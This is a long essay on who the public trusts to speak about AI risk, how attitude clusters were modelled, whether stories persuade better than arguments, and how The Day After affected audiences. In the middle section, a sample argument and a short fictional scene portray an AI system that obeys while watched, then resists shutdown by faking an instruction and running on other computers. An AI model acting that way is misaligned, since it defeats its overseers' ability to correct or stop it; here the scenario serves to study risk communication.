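One in five respondents trusted nobody on AI. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, 31% among Republican women and among people who said they knew nothing about AI, and 29% among conservatives and rural residents. It was also 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn the public, because the most worried people are less likely than average to trust any speaker. The poll can't show whether the distrust or the worry came first.

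The margin of error is 2.2 points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups. For Republican women, it would be about 5 points if the sample included 400 of them. The groups above are probably more distrustful than average, but their ranking may be due to chance.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI, which mentioned that critics warn of "extreme risks", and then rated its risks, including human extinction. The trust question comes last in the published results. If respondents also answered it last, they had just spent several minutes thinking about what could go wrong, which may have lowered their trust in AI companies.

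### AI scientists compared with other scientists

General surveys of trust in professions, such as those Ipsos runs in Britain and elsewhere, have for years placed scientists near the top, and journalists, business leaders and politicians well below them. People view AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked members of a national probability panel of American adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on the same 13 statements, using a scale from 1 to 5. The climate survey had 1,538 respondents in November 2023, and the 2025 survey on AI and general science had 1,716.

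| Average rating (higher is more favourable) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

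People rate AI scientists below scientists in general by 0.26 points on competence and 0.59 on trustworthiness, so they doubt AI scientists' honesty and values more than their expertise. AI scientists score lowest on unintended consequences. Their ratings didn't improve between February 2024 and February 2025, although more Americans were using AI.

People can trust AI researchers most in one poll and rate AI scientists poorly in another, partly because Bryson Gillette compared possible guides on AI safety with each other. A speaker could rank first in that comparison even if people trusted none of them much. The label also matters, because "AI scientists" covers both a professor and an OpenAI employee, and Walter and colleagues didn't separate them.

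The last row of the table may be the most useful for choosing a spokesperson. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in people's views of climate scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 2% for AI scientists. Adding the media people follow raised these figures to 49%, 38% and 7%. Watching Fox News is therefore a much better predictor of someone's view of climate scientists than of their view of AI scientists. At least in early 2025, an AI researcher could speak to conservatives without the disadvantage a climate researcher would have had.

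### Company heads are quoted often and trusted little

CARMA, a firm that analyses media coverage for companies, examined 6,006 articles about AI from the first half of 2026 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that 30% of the commentators in this coverage were chief executives, 25% were other senior executives, 22% were regulators and 14% were academics. But survey respondents trusted academics most, and chief executives were among those they trusted least. Journalists ranked in between, and almost half of respondents trusted them.

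The contrast is plausible, but the method is weak in places. Sanchis writes in the summary that chief executives were "almost half" of the voices, but her chart shows 30%. She doesn't explain how CARMA recruited its respondents, and most countries had only 300 respondents. The articles came from 500 leading outlets, an average of about 12 each over six months. Because CARMA didn't count YouTube or TikTok, the 3% share for "creators" is weak evidence about those platforms.

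Polls of Americans have found little trust in AI companies. In a Pew survey cited by the Future of Life Institute, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that only 12% of the 1,048 adults polled by Morning Consult in May 2026 agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy.

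Most of the other 88% did not call these leaders dishonest, since only 28% of respondents agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% agreed with neither statement. Quinnipiac University (2025) got a similar result when it asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Just 5% thought so and 37% thought not, but 54% didn't know enough to say.

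Many people also don't recognise the companies. When Morning Consult asked about trust in Anthropic in March and April 2026, 73% of Americans had no opinion. If a speaker had been introduced as "a researcher at Anthropic", most Americans would have learned only that the speaker worked for a company. The warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger that September may have changed this.

In the May survey, a third of respondents agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Cynics accuse the same companies of exaggerating the danger. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, the first group may therefore be surprised, while cynics may see the warning as more exaggeration.

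Laughlin also reports whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly, subtracting the share who don't trust each group from the share who do. Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. Schools and universities scored −3, AI companies −14, news organisations −22, Hollywood −27 and the federal government −28. Hollywood's low score doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust its documentaries, because someone who believes them might still object to a studio replacing actors with software.

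### Outside the United States

In the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland combined, 42% of people thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures from a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI. A Swedish survey by Futurion and Seismic (2026) found that people in Sweden were more negative about AI's effects than people in those five countries, especially on disinformation and unemployment.

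People in some countries trust their governments on AI more than American figures would suggest. Sanchis cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which most people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia, while people in rich Western countries were more sceptical. Indians might therefore take an official's warning about AI more seriously than Americans would, although trusting a government to regulate AI is not quite the same as trusting what it says.

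Trust in the products varies even more. Laughlin gives ChatGPT's net trust score in 28 countries, ranging from 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India to 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain and 3.0 in Canada. Respondents in that survey didn't rate speakers, but someone who warns about AI in Nigeria still has to persuade people who mostly trust the best-known chatbot. Someone writing a book for Canadians may assume a suspicion that Nigerian readers don't have.

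### Age, sex, income and party

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison report *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and over. In Laughlin's report, however, 48% of adults over 65 don't trust AI at all, roughly double the rate among millennials. The adults in Bryson Gillette's poll who opposed developing advanced AI under current conditions were also older than average.

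Generation Z had the lowest trust in AI brands of any generation in Morning Consult's tracking, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as the most pessimistic about jobs. The Americans most favourable to AI tend to be between the youngest and oldest adults. People aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to tell Eom and colleagues that AI would greatly benefit society, and millennials trusted AI brands most.

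American women are more worried about AI than American men, but it is unclear by how much. The Seismic Foundation's press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes women as "2.2 times more concerned" but doesn't specify what is 2.2 times higher. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 51.0% of women and 45.1% of men saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, a ratio of 1.13. The gap is also not universal. Across the 28 countries in Laughlin's report, men and women trusted ChatGPT almost equally on average, while in the United States men's net trust was 9 points higher.

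Income matters more for trust in companies. Americans in households earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a score of +11 for responsible use, while those in households earning under $50,000 gave them −22. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that well-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them and poorer people see it as part of one that doesn't, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a company head starts with the largest disadvantage among people who already feel that company heads run their lives.

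Perceived risk barely differs by party, with 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans seeing AI as very or extremely risky for society. Eom and colleagues write that the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but they don't give figures.

Political differences in trust seem to run in opposite directions for AI scientists and AI companies. Conservatives rate AI scientists a little lower than liberals do. But Republicans had a net trust in AI brands of about 18 in April 2026, against 7.4 for Democrats, which Laughlin calls the widest partisan gap in Morning Consult's tracking. Democratic trust had been above 12 the previous October. Democrats might therefore be more receptive than Republicans to a warning from a university professor, and less receptive to the same warning from a company engineer. Testing this would require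 an experiment that varies the speaker.

### What people know, and what they think they know

Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, and 24% scored high, 15% scored low and the rest fell in between. High scorers relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news. They trusted university researchers most, but 26% trusted nobody. Low scorers put equal trust in university researchers, non-profit researchers, and the executives and engineers of AI companies. They were also the only group to pick technology companies as their first choice to decide how advanced AI develops.

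High scorers were also more worried. 79% of them considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, so it is not clear evidence that knowledge leads to concern. Knowing that AI can deceive humans and can take actions to avoid being shut down helped people score well. People often learn those things from warnings about AI, so the test partly measured who had already heard and accepted the warnings.

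Self-rated knowledge shows a different pattern from test scores. Unrestricted development of advanced AI was supported by 46% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert and 52% of people who work in AI, compared with 39% of people who scored low on the test. "People who know about AI" could therefore describe a group that worries more than average or one that is unusually relaxed, depending on whether their knowledge was tested or self-rated.

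### Seismic's twenty clusters

Age and sex give communicators only a rough guide, since nearly half of men are worried too. Seismic tried grouping people by attitude instead. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the five countries, who answered fifteen questions by placing themselves on a slider between two opposing statements.

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the analysts first rescaled the answers to each of the fifteen questions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and weighted them so that every country counted equally. They then used principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping questions with a smaller number of uncorrelated scores. For example, if people who expect AI to destroy jobs also tend to expect it to harm the economy, one score can capture most of both answers. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation.

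To find groups, the analysts fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping clouds:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(x | μ₂, Σ₂) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, Σ_K)

Here x is one person's set of scores and K is the number of clouds. For each cloud, π is the share of people in it, μ is its centre and Σ describes its size and shape. N is the bell-shaped normal distribution in several dimensions. An algorithm alternates between two steps until the fit stops improving. It calculates the probability that each person belongs to each cloud, then moves and reshapes the clouds to match. More clouds always fit better, so the analysts chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion:

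BIC = −2 log L + q log n

L is the probability of the data under the model, q is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. The analysts chose the model with the lowest value, so an extra cloud had to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra quantities it added. This gave twenty clouds, and the analysts assigned each person to the most probable one.

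Seismic then picked out five of the twenty groups because their members were more likely to take civic action and either were more concerned about particular aspects of AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it. It calls these five the Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

The Tech-Positive Urbanites are educated, use AI heavily and are more willing than most to let it manage their money. They are also twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. They protest more than other people and prefer international news. The Globalist Guardians, whom Trippenbach and colleagues call World Guardians, are richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and watch national and local television news. They worry less about their own jobs than about AI making decisions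 in warfare, which 57% mention, and 60% think there is too little regulation.

Enthusiastic users of AI may still be a good audience for a warning. The two groups follow different media, so a local television interview would probably reach more Guardians than Urbanites. The Guardians' distrust of AI developers is a reason to try a speaker from outside the companies, though Seismic didn't test whether that works.

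Seismic describes its results more strongly than its analysis supports. Its chief executive, Sander Volten, calls the five groups places where public opinion is "tinder-dry". But Seismic selected the groups partly for their civic activity, so that activity is not a finding, and people who sign climate petitions may not sign one about AI. The survey also doesn't show which messages or speakers would persuade these groups.

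The clusters are also less distinct than their names suggest. Suppose the model gives someone a 40% chance of being an Urbanite, 35% of being a Guardian and 25% of belonging to another group. The published profile counts that person as an Urbanite and leaves out the uncertainty. A mixture model may also need many clusters to describe opinions that vary continuously, so finding twenty clusters doesn't prove that there are twenty kinds of people.

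The groups are also small. Trippenbach and colleagues estimate that there are 20.2 million Urbanites across the five countries, or about 4% of roughly 475 million adults. If the sample had the same share, it contained about 400 Urbanites, or 80 per country. A percentage for French Urbanites alone could easily be off by ten points.

Different questions also produce different groups. For the *California AI Compass*, the research firm Diffusion and its partners surveyed 1,400 Californians in April and May 2025 and used cluster analysis to divide the whole public into five groups. Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* describes two of these, the Market Optimists (14%) and the Hopeful Regulators (23%), as demographically similar. Both consist largely of mid-career men who are enthusiastic about AI. The Optimists fear that government will stifle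 progress, while the Regulators are strongly Democratic and think government is essential if AI is to serve the public. Advertising targeted by age and sex would not distinguish between them.

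## Why might a story persuade where an argument does not?

A communicator who has found the right audience still has to decide whether to give it an argument or a story. Psychologists use the term narrative persuasion for cases where following a story changes someone's beliefs or attitudes, and they have proposed several ways it might work. Take a warning about loss of control over AI. As an argument, it might read:

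> Companies want AI systems that can finish long tasks unsupervised. Whatever the task, a system can finish it only if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A capable system would also work out that it should obey while people can still switch it off. Years of obedience are therefore weak evidence about what it will do once copies of it run on computers its owners don't control. By then, the owners may have no way to stop it.

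As a short scene, it might go like this:

> For eight months the port's scheduling system had obeyed every command. Marta told it to stop at midnight for maintenance and went home. When she came back at ten to six, all the cranes were moving. She typed the command again. The light on her desk went red, and outside the window a container swung out over the water. She rang her brother, who worked nights at the data centre, and asked why he hadn't cut the power. "You rang at one and told me to leave it on," he said. At one Marta had been asleep. She stayed on the line and heard him throw the switch, but the cranes kept moving.

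In both versions, the system has a long record of obedience, and shutting it down fails because it also runs somewhere else. But the scene leaves out why the system would resist, since Marta could hardly explain that to her brother without stopping the story.

### Absorption

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) proposed that stories change beliefs through transportation, a state in which a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the events of the story. Green and Brock measured transportation by asking readers to rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I could picture myself in the scene of the events described in the narrative".

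In three experiments, 440 students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story contains no argument that malls are dangerous or that such patients need supervision, but across the three experiments, the students who were more absorbed in it agreed more with both ideas.

This doesn't show that absorption changed their minds, because people who already think the world is violent may find a murder story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had measured weeks earlier, and those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became. But a proper test requires changing how absorbed people are, so in a fourth experiment they gave students a story about a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe but can't bring themselves to kill each other. Some students read it normally, while others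 searched it for words too hard for a fourth-grader.

The word search lowered transportation from 63.8 to 59.0, on a scale from 15 to 105. It also lowered agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship from 4.86 to 4.65 out of 7. Students who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50, so the distraction removed more than half of the story's apparent effect. Some of this reduction may be due to poorer comprehension, because students who did the word search remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a recall test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant.

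If transportation works this way, Marta's scene should persuade someone who reads it for pleasure more than someone who proofreads it. Labelling the scene as fiction should hardly matter. Green and Brock told some students that a story was real and others that it was made up, and the label made little difference to their absorption or beliefs. Many students in the first three experiments forgot which label they had seen, but in the fourth nearly all remembered it and the result was the same.

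However, absorption varies with the reader, the text and the situation, as Green and Appel (2024) describe in a review of later research. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students, those who found a story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. A reader who thinks the failed shutdown is far-fetched may never get absorbed, although absorption may also make a story seem more realistic.

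### Taking a character's side

Identification means adopting a character's point of view and goals while following the story. Green and Brock measured how favourably readers rated the characters, which is related but not the same, since a reader can like a character without seeing the world as she does. In the first experiment, the more absorbed half of readers gave the murdered girl 48 points out of 60, and the less absorbed half gave her 43. When Green and Brock tested whether liking the characters explained the link between absorption and beliefs, they found evidence that it did for only one belief, that crime doesn't pay.

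Anneke de Graaf and colleagues came closer to testing the cause in 2012. They used two versions of the same story, each told from the perspective of one of two characters who disagreed, and readers leaned towards the opinion of the character they had followed. By the same logic, Marta's scene should worry people less if it follows an engineer who is sure that she typed the wrong command.

The argument has no characters, so the only source a reader can judge is its writer. Green and Brock point out that a character in a story can act as a source too. This could help speakers whom people distrust. An employee of an AI company might gain more from telling Marta's story than a university professor would, because readers may come to trust Marta whatever they think of the employee. This is speculative, since none of these experiments varied both the speaker and the form.

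### Fewer objections

A reader of the argument can object to its second sentence by asking why engineers wouldn't just build a system that doesn't mind being switched off. Marta's scene contains no general claim that a reader could reject this way.

In 2002, Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed that people absorbed in a story and its characters are less likely to come up with objections. They started from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory in which a good argument changes minds most durably when people think it through. Emily Moyer-Gusé added in 2008 that people resist when they feel pushed, and that a story may not feel like a push. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) raises the possibility that a story's effect also fades faster if absorbed readers think less about the issue.

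To measure doubt, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back over the murder story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled between 10 and 11. This fits the theory, but it could also mean that noticing false passages made readers less absorbed.

Experiments that randomly assign people to a story or another kind of message avoid this problem. In *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, Ratcliff and Sun pooled 15 results from nine experiments that compared the two. Stories produced less counter-arguing (r = −0.13, or about a quarter of a standard deviation).

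Fewer objections don't always help the communicator. In three experiments reported in *Strategic Storytelling*, putting facts in a story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less so, presumably because people following a plot also pay less attention to good evidence. Marta's scene could therefore be a worse choice than the plain argument if that argument would convince most people who thought it through.

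### Scenes that come to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic and demonstrated it in the 1970s with lists of names. When a list contained fewer women than men but the women were more famous, most people thought it contained more women.

Stories may benefit from this because, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they come to mind more easily than statistics. When asked a week later to estimate the chance of losing control of AI, someone who read about Marta may remember the cranes, while someone who read the argument may remember only that there was one. But remembering the cranes might raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a port accident more than their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone,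 so a researcher would have to ask about both.

Things that are hard to imagine can also seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. When the symptoms were concrete, like a headache, students thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were vague, like an inflamed liver, they thought they were less likely to catch it than students who hadn't tried to imagine it. Someone who tries to picture the "permanent disempowerment of humanity" and fails may become less worried. The story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book at least gives readers something to picture.

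### Stories compared with no message

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, provide strong evidence that stories persuade people more than no message does. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions, and behaviors*, found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it (37 studies), 0.19 with attitudes (40 studies), 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, although only five studies had measured behaviour. These correlations are equivalent to differences of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations.

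More recent work suggests a smaller effect. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) collected randomised experiments on films, television, radio drama and podcasts. Compared with nothing or an unrelated message, a story moved people an average of 0.24 standard deviations towards its message. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who watched or heard a story ended up closer to its message than 59% of those who hadn't.

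The setting seems to make a large difference. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories, where people have to sit and watch, and 0.11 in field experiments, where the range of plausible values included zero. Effects measured at least a week later were only slightly smaller than immediate ones, but the two sets of measurements mostly came from different studies. When researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly, the effect nearly always declined.

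Rahmani and colleagues also looked at how important people think an issue is, which is close to salience. Only four studies measured this, and their average effect of 0.16 could easily be due to chance. A film might therefore convince viewers that AI is dangerous without making it a higher priority for them.

### Stories compared with arguments

The comparison groups behind those figures didn't read an argument, so the figures don't show that a story persuades better than an argument. Far fewer experiments have compared a story with a non-narrative message on the same subject. The table lists the two kinds of comparison separately.

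| What researchers compared | Source | Studies or comparisons | Average advantage of the story, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and no message, or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | 63 | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Story and equivalent non-narrative message | Rahmani and colleagues | 14 | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |
| Story and non-narrative message, measured at once | Oschatz and Marker | 14 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
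| Story and non-narrative message, measured later | Oschatz and Marker | 14 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |

The top two averages are almost the same, but the evidence behind them is very different. In the second row, the true average could be anything from a small disadvantage to a large advantage. The averages also come from different experiments, so subtracting one row from the other would not show that arguments do nothing.

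Oschatz and Marker have the clearest evidence in favour of stories. Each of the 14 studies they analysed measured people immediately and again later, after about two months on average, and the small advantage of stories persisted. The effects of both kinds of message could still have faded at the same rate. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies, reports a similar average effect, with a correlation of 0.063 (about 0.13 standard deviations).

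These averages may not apply to AI. All but two of the studies Oschatz and Marker reviewed were about health, where the speaker often wants people to book a screening test or give up smoking. They found that stories had an advantage in changing attitudes and intentions, but no clear advantage in changing beliefs, and someone warning about advanced AI is asking people to believe something unfamiliar. Results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, so a particular story could be far more persuasive than average, or less persuasive than an argument.

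Oschatz and Marker estimated that transportation, or absorption in the story, accounted for 0.01 standard deviations of a story's effect immediately after exposure, and an amount indistinguishable from zero later. They warn that the estimate is imprecise because few studies had measured transportation. But it gives little support to the idea that absorption is the main reason a story persuades better than an argument.

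It is also unclear whether film works better than print. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. In Oschatz and Marker's studies, the immediate advantage was larger in print (0.23 against 0.08), though that difference could be due to chance.

Whether stories persuade better than statistics depends on the topic and the outcome measured. For health messages, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude, and intention* reports that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised people's perception of environmental risks, especially on video.

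*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade people more than statistics do when they are emotionally engaged, for instance because a threat is severe or affects them personally. Statistics are more persuasive when engagement is low, as with mild threats, subjects other than health, or problems that affect other people. AI is hard to place because a catastrophe would be severe, but it isn't a health issue and many people may think of it as someone else's problem.

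The main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Rahmani and colleagues suggest this because participants in several studies enjoyed the story more than the equivalent information. For example, viewers found a story film about cervical cancer detection more interesting than a didactic film on the same topic. But none of the experiments that compared the two forms let people choose whether to watch, so this idea is untested too. If it is true, Marta's scene could change more minds than the argument even if both were equally persuasive to anyone who read them.

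### An experiment with AI risks

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a 2024 summary of an honours project led by Tabi Ward, describes an experiment on vividness with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Ward and her co-authors wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

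Concern rose after every story, but slightly more when the story had an individual victim. It was 0.06 lower on the study's scale when the story used statistics instead of a victim (standard error 0.03, p = 0.016). Given the sample size, this implies a gap of about 0.11 standard deviations, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial concern.

Readers also rated the victim stories as more vivid. (The chart caption has this the other way round, presumably by mistake, since the text and the statistics agree.) In a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the parts that run through different factors, vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06. How controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none of it.

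This fits the idea that vivid images raise concern, but Ward and her co-authors varied the victim and only measured vividness. A story about one suffering person may also be sadder or easier to follow, and these or other differences that accompany vividness could explain the concern. The researchers didn't check whether readers remembered the victim stories better or thought the harm more likely, so the experiment didn't test the availability heuristic.

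The gap between versions is stronger evidence than the overall rise in concern. A demand effect probably raised concern in both groups, but it would largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

The stories were also short, and the authors edited them from drafts ChatGPT wrote in June 2023. A skilled novelist might have produced a bigger gap. The readers were members of the public recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, so they had a reason to finish a story they might otherwise have skipped. Outside an experiment, a story also has to compete with other messages, and one story-like message did poorly when the Seismic Foundation tested several against each other.

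The listed risks do not include loss of control, which has no real victims to write about. The chemical weapons story is the closest to a catastrophe, and the version about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent was the most compelling. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. A story about an invented victim, such as Marta, can apparently be compelling too.

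The summary's advice goes beyond what the experiment tested. It suggests replacing a well-known thought experiment, in which someone asks an AI for a copy of a strawberry identical down to its cells, with a description of AI systems that earn money and rent hardware until there are billions of them. The description may well be easier to picture, but it has no individual victim, and the participants didn't read either the description or the thought experiment.

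## What did films about nuclear war and climate change do to their audiences?

Most of the experiments on stories involved people who had agreed to read or watch what researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, people choose a film, argue about it with friends and read newspaper coverage of it, and campaigners may use it to recruit viewers. Researchers have studied several films about nuclear war and climate change under these conditions, so those films are the closest precedents for popular works about advanced AI.

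The most studied of these films is *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. It follows farmers, doctors and airmen in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear war and its aftermath. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film. The director, Nicholas Meyer, preferred television to cinema because he didn't want "to preach to the converted".

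Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, got copies of the film before the broadcast and sent local groups kits for organising viewing parties. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives who believed in deterrence dreaded the broadcast because they expected much the same effect. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the next day in case viewers needed them, and other groups set up hotlines, which received few calls.

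### Surveys before and after *The Day After*

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze didn't change, nor did opposition to unilateral disarmament or beliefs about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be.

If about 80% of each group favoured a freeze, a survey of this size would have a margin of error of around five points on the change. The film could therefore have converted three in every hundred viewers, or 3 million people, without the survey detecting it. But the large shift in opinion that both sides expected clearly didn't happen.

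The one clear change favoured President Reagan. Before the film, nearly 47% of respondents refused to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a candidate for the next year's election, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards 58% refused. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people gather behind their leader when they feel threatened. Another possible explanation is ABC's interview straight after the film with the secretary of state, George Shultz, who called nuclear war unacceptable and said the administration wanted fewer weapons. Some of the people who answered the phone survey late that evening may have just heard him.

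Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) reported different results in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had watched the film.

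The two studies may disagree partly because they began measuring opinion at different times. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had already seen weeks of magazine covers, warnings to parents and arguments about propaganda. If this publicity changed people's views, Adams's first interviews came too late to detect the change.

Schofield and Pavelchak suspect that the publicity around the film had an effect, because many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. This makes the film's own effect hard to isolate. If the publicity influenced non-viewers, comparing them with viewers would understate the film's effect. But both groups may have been reacting to something else, such as the Soviet delegation's walkout from arms talks in Geneva on 23 November, three days after the broadcast.

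Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the research and concluded that the main effect was to make people think about nuclear war more, whether or not they had watched. This effect faded after several weeks. People also came to expect a bleaker aftermath. In a study by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, for example, they became more pessimistic about shelters, food and medical care. Viewers with less education were the most likely to think and worry more about nuclear war. People who read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others also thought about it more.

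Fiske cites 14 papers that found no effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. She offers several reasons, the simplest being that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so few were left to persuade. Also, nobody in the film argues for a freeze or any other policy.

A few studies fit this summary less well. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) reports that 63 students felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film than before it, while students who hadn't seen it became more favourable to nuclear warfare. But Steyaert concedes that most other studies didn't find this, and results from a class of volunteers are weak evidence about the film's 100 million viewers.

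Sources also disagree about what viewers did. According to Overpeck, the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. Fiske writes that there was no flood of calls or letters to the government or the media. Both could be true, because a small fraction of a very large audience can overwhelm a switchboard. ABC counted 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. People also called antinuclear groups, though mostly to ask for information.

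Fiske's description of antinuclear activists helps explain why so few viewers took action. Activists thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could help prevent it. *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war but gave them no reason to feel they could prevent it, and Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents felt less able to do so after watching the film than before.

Adams later studied *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series with the opposite politics, in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. Critics feared it would turn Americans against the UN. According to a column published by the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 49% of his sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50% of those he polled again thought so afterwards.

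### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

The most ambitious claim about *The Day After* is that it helped change Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) lists the film among the events of autumn 1983 that led to a "stark reversal" in both. No survey could test this claim, because it concerns a single viewer.

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Mental Floss also quotes his conclusion that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". Deterrence was already his policy, and Gizmodo argues that he thought the film vindicated it. People who tell the story often leave out his conclusion, or say that the film changed his mind about nuclear policy.

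In his memoirs, Reagan connected the film with his belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. Overpeck writes that Reagan responded by pushing for faster research on missile defence, a programme he had announced that March. He also went ahead with new missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on Reagan's foreign policy.

The film may have had a slower effect on Reagan. In January 1984 he gave a markedly softer speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Other events may also have contributed to these changes. In early November 1983 the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a real attack. On 18 November, according to the Reagan Foundation's page for another *Diary Entry* (1983), the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of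 Staff briefed Reagan on America's own plan for nuclear war, which he found sobering. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 presumably mattered more than the film. According to a popular story, Reagan sent Meyer a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth.

The film clearly upset Reagan, but the evidence that it changed what he did is much weaker. Still, even a small effect on his later choices could matter more than all the effects that the surveys looked for and did not find.

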